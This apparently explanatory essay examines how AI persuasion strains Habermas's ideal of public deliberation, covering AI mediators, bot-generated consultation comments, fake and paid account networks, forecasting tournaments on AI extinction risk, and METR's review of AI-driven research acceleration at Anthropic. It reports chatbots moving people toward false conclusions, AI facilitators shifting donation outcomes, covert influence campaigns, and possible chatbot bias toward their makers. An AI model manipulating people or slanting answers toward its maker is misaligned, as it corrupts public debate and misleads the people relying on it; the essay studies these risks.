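The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the rules he thought such a discussion needs. Speakers mustn't contradict themselves. They must assert only what they believe, and when asked for a justification, they must give one or explain why they won't. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce new ones, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them.

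He thought a rule of conduct is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a discussion of this kind. Laws need a similar agreement among citizens, reached through a legislative process that the law itself sets up. In practice, people form opinions through newspapers, associations and conversations, and these opinions reach parliament, which turns them into laws. If this goes well, citizens can see themselves as authors of the laws they have to obey.

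Habermas knew that real debate falls short of this. His 1962 book on the public sphere described the coffee houses and salons where private people, nearly all of them educated men with property, began to criticise governments. He also thought that public relations had since turned much of public debate into a sham that companies and governments could easily manipulate, so his theory already had to account for hired persuaders. Others, such as the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, denied that reasons from the public steer political decisions at all, in which case cheap persuasion would do less damage to those decisions.

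### Which rules a chatbot breaks

Chatbots most obviously break the rule about sincerity. McKenna points out that human persuaders have "skin in the game", because they either believe what they argue or have to look as if they do. A chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong and then that it is fine, with no commitment to either. McKenna compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without regard for the truth. But McKenna also notes that people often lie because they have a stake in the conclusion, so a speaker without one isn't always worse.

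Sincerity matters more for some kinds of reasons than for others. Suppose a council wants to cut a bus route. If someone writes in to point out that the council counted passengers only during the school holidays, the letter is equally useful whoever wrote it, because the council can check the claim. If someone writes "I take this bus to dialysis three times a week", that is a reason to keep the route only if the patient exists. Councils consult people largely to learn about needs like this, and a campaign can now use a chatbot to invent any number of patients.

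Chatbots are only partly accountable for what they say. They can justify a claim on request, often more patiently than a person would, but they lose nothing if the justification fails. If a resident points out an error a campaign's chatbot made about the bus route, the chatbot may admit the error and then repeat it to the next resident. A councillor who did this at a public meeting would soon lose the audience's trust.

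AI persuasion doesn't break Habermas's rule against coercion, since nobody has to listen to a chatbot. But in the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones. When that happens, people's free agreement doesn't show that the better argument won. Habermas's rules also let everyone speak but have no provision for a participant who speaks ten thousand times.

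### Who supplies the arguments

People who think the ideal survives say it concerns reasons, not who gives them. People in the coffee houses were supposed to set rank aside and judge a duke's argument by the same standard as a shopkeeper's. A devil's advocate is also insincere, but can still improve a discussion. This view is right about reasons that anyone can check, such as the passenger count, but it doesn't help a listener who has just heard thirty claims in fifteen minutes and can check two of them.

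McKenna worries more about who produces arguments than about whether they are sincere. Nobody can think of every good argument on an issue by themselves, so people depend on what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", which includes the media, universities and think tanks. Ideally, it would supply a representative sample of arguments, with the central ones on every side and a proportionate number of weaker ones. AI could distort this sample because it produces arguments in bulk and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models.

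Even good arguments can mislead people if they hear far more from one side. Suppose there are six good arguments for a road scheme and six against it. Supporters send the council one letter per argument, and opponents use a chatbot to send a hundred versions of each of their letters. A councillor who reads 20 of the 606 letters at random has an 82% chance of seeing no argument for the road, even if every letter is accurate and well reasoned.

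McKenna admits people will disagree about which samples are representative, since each side tends to think the balance of arguments favours it. The point about a few companies also seems weaker than the point about bulk, because in one experiment described earlier, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading one. A campaign therefore doesn't need to own a frontier model to flood a council with letters.

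Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that the companies could gain power even if every user had equal access to their models, because the companies decide which positions a model will argue for. Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same model, so its skill roughly cancels out. If the company then stops it from arguing for one side, that side has to rely on people. Going by the gaps between AI and human persuaders in the researchers' experiments, that side's persuasive effect would be about 5 points lower with champion debaters and 8 points lower with ordinary volunteers, at least until the effects faded.

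Users can easily notice an outright refusal and switch to another company, but a slightly weaker essay for one side is much harder to spot. Tests with paired prompts, like Anthropic's, can catch this, though somebody still has to decide which questions have two sides that deserve equal treatment. Most people are probably glad that GPT-5.2 usually won't promote conspiracy theories. They might feel differently if a company decided that arguing for a wealth tax was also unacceptable.

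Cheap advocacy also helps people who could never afford an advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention small charities and grassroots activists. A tenants' group, for example, can now answer a developer's forty-page report in an evening. Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the US consumer finance agency had risen fivefold by September 2026, mainly because ordinary people were using AI to file them. The rise doesn't show that more people got a fair result, but many of those who complained may not have known how to write up a grievance before.

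Access to AI can improve the marketplace by McKenna's own standard. For example, if only the developer had a consultant before, giving the tenants a chatbot makes the arguments more representative. But if both sides already had good advocates, AI may favour whichever side can pay to spread its arguments further.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people deliberate without arguing for a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system tested on 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group, usually five people, wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed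 the group the winning statements. Members then ranked these statements themselves and privately criticised the top one, and the system wrote a new version.

The researchers compared the system with people by making one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and offering a bonus for statements the group liked best. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that AI is better than a professional. Groups seemed to converge in much the same way when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure, rather than the AI, may have caused the convergence.

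The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question. Agreement grew by about 8 percentage points after mediation, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. The revised statements gave minority views a weight of 36%, although minorities made up only 29% of members on average. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

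Agreement isn't evidence that a group followed the better argument, though. The questions had no known answers, the system doesn't check facts, and it chooses the statements it expects people to endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be built around reaching consensus. That reading is debatable, since Habermas defined discourse as speech that aims at rationally motivated agreement. But a system that maximises endorsement can produce agreement that isn't rationally motivated. Members also never question each other, so nobody has to defend a claim.

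Groups that have to find a correct answer provide a better test. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. In some groups, an AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. With the AI, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without it.

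This is the best evidence so far that AI can help a group follow reasons. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the private facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7. However, a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI were unanimous much more often. Some of the gain in correct decisions may have come from members agreeing more rather than judging better.

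Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a similar experiment with 1,475 people, GPT-4o got groups to share more information, but neither it nor human facilitators significantly affected the groups' decisions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had 879 people divide real donations between charities after five-minute discussions. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants said the AI made discussions more inclusive, although measures of who took part showed no improvement. They also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI shifted the donations.

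### Comments that nobody wrote

In October 2023, the British government invited public comments on plans that included restricting disposable vapes. This appears to be the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes research on it by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. The health department had classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots, and nearly all of these opposed the restrictions. Among the rest, 79.6% supported the plans on disposable vapes, according to a newspaper report quoted in Black's *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (2026). If the department had counted every response, support would have been under a fifth.

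Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the suspect responses, which headlines blamed on AI, contained only multiple-choice answers. The study couldn't verify the department's classification or find out who sent them. This attempt to distort a headcount tells us little about AI-written arguments, since a simple script could have done it. The department ignored those responses and the ban went ahead, so the attempt also failed.

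A Californian case is closer to what people fear. In June 2025, the air quality board for greater Los Angeles considered a plan to phase out gas appliances. More than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. Most items before the board get fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The board rejected the plan 7 to 5. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, several said they had never written or authorised the messages, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), published by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigns for rules like these.

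The newspaper concluded that the comments almost certainly influenced the vote. That is plausible given the narrow margin, but nobody knows how the members would have voted without the comments. If the comments did matter, it was probably because they seemed to come from 20,000 residents. One excellent AI-written letter with the same arguments would hardly have had that effect.

### Accounts that agree with each other

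Coordinated AI accounts can create the same false impression in a live debate. Suppose 40 people are discussing bus fares online, and 24 of them support an increase. If someone adds 20 AI accounts that oppose it, support appears to fall from 60% to 40%, though nobody has changed their mind. Each account can have its own history and make its own argument, so moderators can't find them by looking for identical posts. The accounts can also reply to objections, which older bots did badly.

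Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to converse with the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. Neither finding shows how many accounts a single group controls. In the secret experiment on Reddit, one team ran 34 accounts.

Debate can also become more uniform without anyone coordinating it. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on can narrow when they keep learning from each other's output. If a thousand people sincerely ask the same chatbot why fares should stay low, they may post much the same five reasons. A moderator could mistake the posts for a coordinated campaign, and a reader could assume that each person had thought the question through independently.

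### Repairs and what they cost

Citizens' assemblies deal with false identities by choosing members by lottery and checking who they are. Members also meet and question each other, which makes them answer for what they say. But members give up their anonymity to the organisers, and everyone else can only watch. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes this as part of a trade-off the political scientist James Fishkin identified between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. Careful consultation can also be slow. The American rules for allocating donated kidneys improved after patients, doctors and experts argued them through, but it took 20 years.

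AI mediation might make assemblies faster and larger, but somewhat less fair. If the system predicts people's preferences less accurately when they write in non-standard English, they will have less influence. Using AI could also leave an assembly with too few people who are sceptical about it. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical about AI.

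*Habermolt* (2026) notes that even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This saves time by removing the basis for legitimacy in Habermas's theory, since a person whose representative agreed to a law hasn't heard the reasons for it. A representative that told its owner the two strongest objections to their view would preserve more of Habermas's ideal.

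Disclosure rules could require campaigns to say when AI wrote a message and who paid for it. The experiments on labels suggest that disclosing AI use would hardly make messages less persuasive. It could also stigmatise people who use AI because they have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. Disclosing who paid is more useful, because readers then know who selected the facts. But a rule that covered individuals as well as campaigns would end anonymous political writing, which has protected many people with good reason to fear a government or an employer. A rule that applied only above a certain level of spending would do less harm, though it would miss someone who runs a thousand accounts on a small budget.

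An Irish office that handles disputes over access to environmental information stopped accepting appeals by email after staff complained of long AI-generated texts with errors and irrelevant references, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). People must now appeal by post or through a web form with a word limit. Staff pointed out that anyone could paste AI text into the form, and worried about people who find online forms difficult. Each appeal also costs €50. A similar fee in California would have added €1 million to the cost of sending 20,000 comments, but every resident who wanted to object to a rule would also have had to pay €50.

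Agencies could avoid most of these problems by no longer treating the number of comments as a measure of opinion. They could accept any comment from anyone, answer each distinct argument once, and survey randomly chosen residents to find out how many people hold each view. The main drawback is that the arguments have to be sorted, and with 20,000 comments, agencies would probably need another AI system to do it. They would also still have to check claims about personal need.

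Equal access to advocacy would mean giving every side a capable model at public expense, much as courts provide lawyers for people who can't afford one. This would help the tenants facing a developer. But a court case usually has two sides, and somebody would have to decide how many sides a housing dispute has and which groups speak for them. The supplier's model could still write better for some sides than for others, and a law forcing the supplier to argue for every position would restrict its freedom of speech. McKenna expects people to divide over any such conditions the same way they divide over the issue itself. For example, people who distrust a vaccine won't accept that a chatbot promoting it meets the conditions for fair use.

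### Testing whether groups follow reasons

Researchers could test whether groups still decide based on reasons by adding AI advocates to the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues used. In some groups, they would change the facts so that a different candidate was best. In others, they would keep the facts the same but give one candidate ten AI advocates instead of one. If changing the facts raised that candidate's share of the choices by 35 points and adding advocates raised it by 5, reasons would still influence the choice far more than the number of advocates. If each change raised it by 20 points, the number of advocates would matter as much as the facts. Detecting a drop in correct decisions from 56% to 46% would take about 390 groups of three, or nearly 1,200 people, in each condition.

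A similar test could use real consultations. Some officials, chosen at random, would receive all the comments, while others would receive a list stating each distinct argument once. If the first group's recommendations leaned further than the second's towards the side that sent more comments, officials would be responding to volume.

Disputes about values have no correct answer to score, but researchers could measure whether people understood the other side's reasons. McKenna cites John Stuart Mill's remark that someone who knows only their own side of a case "knows little of that". After a debate about the bus route, researchers could ask people who wanted to cut it to give the best reason for keeping it, then ask the route's passengers whether that reason stated their case fairly. Researchers would have to ask in person, because people at home could have a chatbot answer for them.

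## What it means for public argument about AI

People arguing about whether AI could wipe out humanity this century have nothing to count, as they could count passengers in an argument about a bus route, and few of them can check the technical claims on either side. Most prominent speakers also have something to gain. AI companies want customers and investors, chipmakers want to export, and safety groups need donors. All of them can have a chatbot write their case, whether they argue that AI is dangerous or that such fears are silly.

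### How far argument has moved informed people

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people forecast existential risks, including those from AI, and tried to change each other's minds. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages and could earn money for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

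According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* puts the median forecast for extinction caused by AI at 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

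The tournament had flaws as a test of argument. Participants commenting on the results complained that they had argued in written threads with mostly anonymous strangers, and one said they often waited more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

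In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. It chose eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments weren't the reason their forecasts had changed.

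Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo human thinking in nearly every economically important field by 2100. But they disagreed about how fast the consequences would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, they gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

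Views have moved more as AI has improved. In April and May 2026, panellists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved without an organised debate. The panellists may also have read new arguments in those months, but the change fits the sceptics' statement in 2023 that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory.

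The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. If it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. The best model had nearly reached that level on 8 May, while the survey was still open, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

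### What lasting disagreement shows about the arguments

The results of the adversarial collaboration suggest that the arguments on both sides were weak but not worthless. Moving from the sceptics' 0.10% to the worried group's 25% means multiplying the odds by 333. A good argument, with a likelihood ratio of 3, would move a sceptic only from 0.10% to 0.30%. Closing the gap would take between five and six independent arguments that good, or about a hundred with a ratio of 1.06. The sceptics multiplied their odds by 1.2, and the worried group multiplied theirs by 0.75.

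Such small changes may have been reasonable, since people who have followed a debate for years have already taken most of its arguments into account. The institute also picked people who disagreed strongly, so it left out anyone who had moved to the middle because of earlier arguments.

The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast the future. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. This is sensible only if the peers judge for themselves rather than all waiting for each other.

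Track records might show whom to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had done better than most participants expected on all four measures of its progress. One was reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts had given each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four results depend on the same surge in AI progress, so the right figure is much lower.

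These results are evidence about how fast AI improves, which is a separate question from whether it will kill anyone. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The more accurate forecasters did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

The estimates may be unreliable. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such numbers. But even a much smaller effect could matter when the dispute is between 0.12% and 20%.

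### When every objection has an answer

In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested another way for outsiders to judge arguments. A reader who finds no flaw in an argument may have missed one. But if knowledgeable critics have repeatedly failed to refute it, that is good evidence that it is sound. Armstrong thought critics had consistently failed to refute the argument for AI risk, and he attributed 30% of its strength to the argument itself and 70% to their failure.

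He is right if the critics are independent and the replies are honest. Suppose that after reading the reply, a fair reader still finds an expert's objection convincing 30% of the time if the argument is unsound and 10% of the time if it is sound. If ten independent objections all fail, the likelihood ratio in favor of soundness is (0.9 / 0.7)¹⁰, or about 12, which is far higher than most arguments can have.

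Chatbots remove most of this value. If defenders can use them to answer persuasively nine in ten of the objections that would have convinced the reader, right or wrong, the two success rates fall to 3% and 1%. Mass-produced objections don't help either. One commenter told Armstrong that millions of incoherent computer-generated critiques of creationism wouldn't affect his confidence. Today's would be coherent, but ten objections from the same model may be worth little more than one because they share its blind spots.

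| How ten objections failed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the argument is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent experts made them, and honest people replied | 12 | 93% |
| Ten independent experts made them, and a chatbot defused nine in ten of the convincing ones | 1.2 | 55% |
| One chatbot made all ten, with the same blind spots | 1.3 | 56% |

Armstrong said that answering critics of AI risk had become "a kind of paint-by-numbers process". He took this to mean that the critics kept making the same mistakes. It could also mean that the argument is flexible enough to absorb any objection. Chatbots are very good at writing such formulaic replies. Armstrong was also judging a debate in which he had written some of the replies. He accepted that his verdict was a judgement call that others needn't share.

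Sceptics, in turn, treat an argument's failure to persuade as evidence against it. One commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that when a complicated argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, this is an "extremely strong signal" that it isn't good enough. That would be true if those people nearly always accepted sound arguments. But the sceptical forecasters in the collaboration distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, so they might well have rejected a sound one. If a forecaster accepts 30% of sound arguments of this kind and 10% of unsound ones, a rejection is only about 1.3 times as likely when the argument is unsound as when it is sound. The nine superforecasters also spent eight weeks talking to each other, so their judgements weren't independent.

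The sceptics' arguments did little to move the worried experts, so if failing to convince informed opponents counts against a case, it counts against both sides. Chatbots also weaken the sceptics' claim, because within a minute they can give anyone a fluent reason to dismiss a new warning. The same commenter suspected the worried experts of bias, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. People who work at AI companies have an equally obvious motive to think the risk is small, and neither motive affects how dangerous AI is.

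An objection is more informative when it forces the other side to admit an error, because such an admission is much harder to fake than another clever reply. For example, a blogger called titotal showed that the Forecasting Research Institute had framed a question wrongly in its survey of AI experts, and the institute revised its report.

### Fake supporters and paid ones

Readers who can't judge the arguments may look at how many people seem to hold each view, which gives campaigners a reason to invent supporters. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* reports that the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, identified a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts. Since November 2025 the accounts had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mainly against limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Most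 posed as ordinary Americans, such as day traders and a nurse's aide.

Nvidia, which makes the chips, told the Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and was trying to find out who ran them. Many of the replies to lawmakers were insults rather than arguments. Six accounts made the same point in nearly the same words, whereas a good chatbot would probably have varied the wording.

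OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that tried to manipulate the American debate on AI and technology policy. One group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and produced posts criticising data centres, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that the campaigns don't seem to have worked. X later found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* reports that only about 200 of them had posted about data centres.

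OpenAI needs data centres, so it had a reason to publicise its findings about fake opposition to them. Those findings can still be true, but they don't show that opposition in general is fake. In a survey cited in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

Paid supporters are harder to spot because they are real people. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reports allegations that 80 influencers took part in a paid campaign. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* describes signs of a similar campaign against a bill to review chip exports, though the evidence for payment was circumstantial. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against big technology companies, cites a WIRED investigation into undisclosed influencer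 advertisements from Build American AI, an industry-funded group. Investigators like these mostly watch the industry, so their work can't show how often its critics pay for support.

If one client controls 400 accounts, readers should count them as one voice at most. Readers who find out about the campaign should discard any confidence they gained from it, but the discovery doesn't show that exports are dangerous. Similarly, learning that a chatbot wrote a leaflet for a safety group or an AI company is no reason to think the leaflet is wrong.

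Chatbots also answer questions about AI policy directly, and the companies that make them have a stake in the answers. A chatbot biased towards its maker's views might exaggerate the risks of AI rather than play them down. A version of Claude that favoured Anthropic's views might do this, for example, because Anthropic's chief executive has called on the industry to slow down.

It is still largely unknown whether chatbots favour their makers, but researchers could test this by having several models grade criticisms of several companies. Suppose Claude gives a criticism of Anthropic 60 out of 100 and a criticism of OpenAI 70, while GPT gives the same two criticisms 70 and 60. Each model then favours its own maker. If both models instead give the criticism of Anthropic the lower mark, that criticism is probably just weaker.

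### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Some disputes about AI concern the present, such as whether AI is already speeding up AI research, which could bring dangerous abilities sooner than governments expect. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. It interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

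METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of a common index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

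METR's figure is a measurement, so someone who thinks argument strength is no longer evidence could still take it seriously while ignoring every essay on this subject. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers can't inspect the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR, much as Hardwig trusted physicists about relativity.

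Relying on METR is better than relying on an advocate who quotes three favourable studies out of ten, because METR saw far more than it could publish. It was free to state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. But it could see only what Anthropic showed it, and midway through the review Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

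Goldman advised looking at an expert's interests and track record. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it did accept free use of its models, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has also published evidence against a speed-up, which makes it much more informative than an evaluator that reported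 acceleration every time. In its 2025 trial, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was true, but "about 2" would have given readers a better idea of the speedup. No outsider could have noticed this from the public text alone.

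Commentators soon built further arguments on METR's report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, made one of the most detailed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving at more than twice the old rate to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, which is right if computing power previously supplied between a third and a half of the progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

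Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Any reader who can handle powers can check the middle step without trusting anyone. If labour has a weight of *s* between 0 and 1 in producing better algorithms, and those algorithms improve *g* times as fast with no extra computing power, then:

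speed-up in labour = g^(1/s)

| Weight of labour | Labour speed-up if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Labour speed-up if algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The formula is right, but the answer depends heavily on a weight that nobody has measured well. Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to the speed-up of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. The 2025 trial is a reason not to lean on this, since those developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. (AI tools were much weaker then, so their mistake doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong now.)

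AI models acting as critics can help readers examine the public part of the evidence. A reader could ask one which of METR's figures fits the headline least well, and it might pick the estimate of only 1.4 for all developers' models together. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A critic can explain why this matters, but it can't use evidence that Anthropic has removed to settle the question.

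It also matters who made the AI that checks an argument. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, published his own model of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, and disclosed that Claude had checked the maths but no second person had. Anthropic makes Claude. This hardly matters for algebra, which anyone can redo, but would matter if a reader asked Claude whether to believe the 1.9 or the 1.4.

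Forecasts show who expected the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's figure, and thinks that people who were should ask what they had got wrong. Greenblatt's forecast may still prove right, because METR's estimate falls as low as 1.1 under some analyses of the data.

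People who disagree about the acceleration could forecast next year's progress. By October 2027, Anthropic's models should gain about 1.9 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace if the faster pace continues, but only about one year's worth if the acceleration was a one-off jump. Assuming that such forecasts typically miss by half a year's worth, a gain of 1.9 would be about five times as likely if the faster pace had continued as if there had been a one-off jump. Seeing that gain would raise a reader's confidence that the faster pace had continued from 50% to 83%. The two sides would first have to agree on harder benchmarks, because Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on the current ones. They could also follow other indicators of automation, such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan,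 Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking.

Waiting a year may be too slow if research is accelerating. A second evaluator with the same access could check the claims sooner and add independent evidence. Ten more essays about METR's report would add almost nothing, because they would all rely on the same evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people the company didn't choose examine what it redacted.
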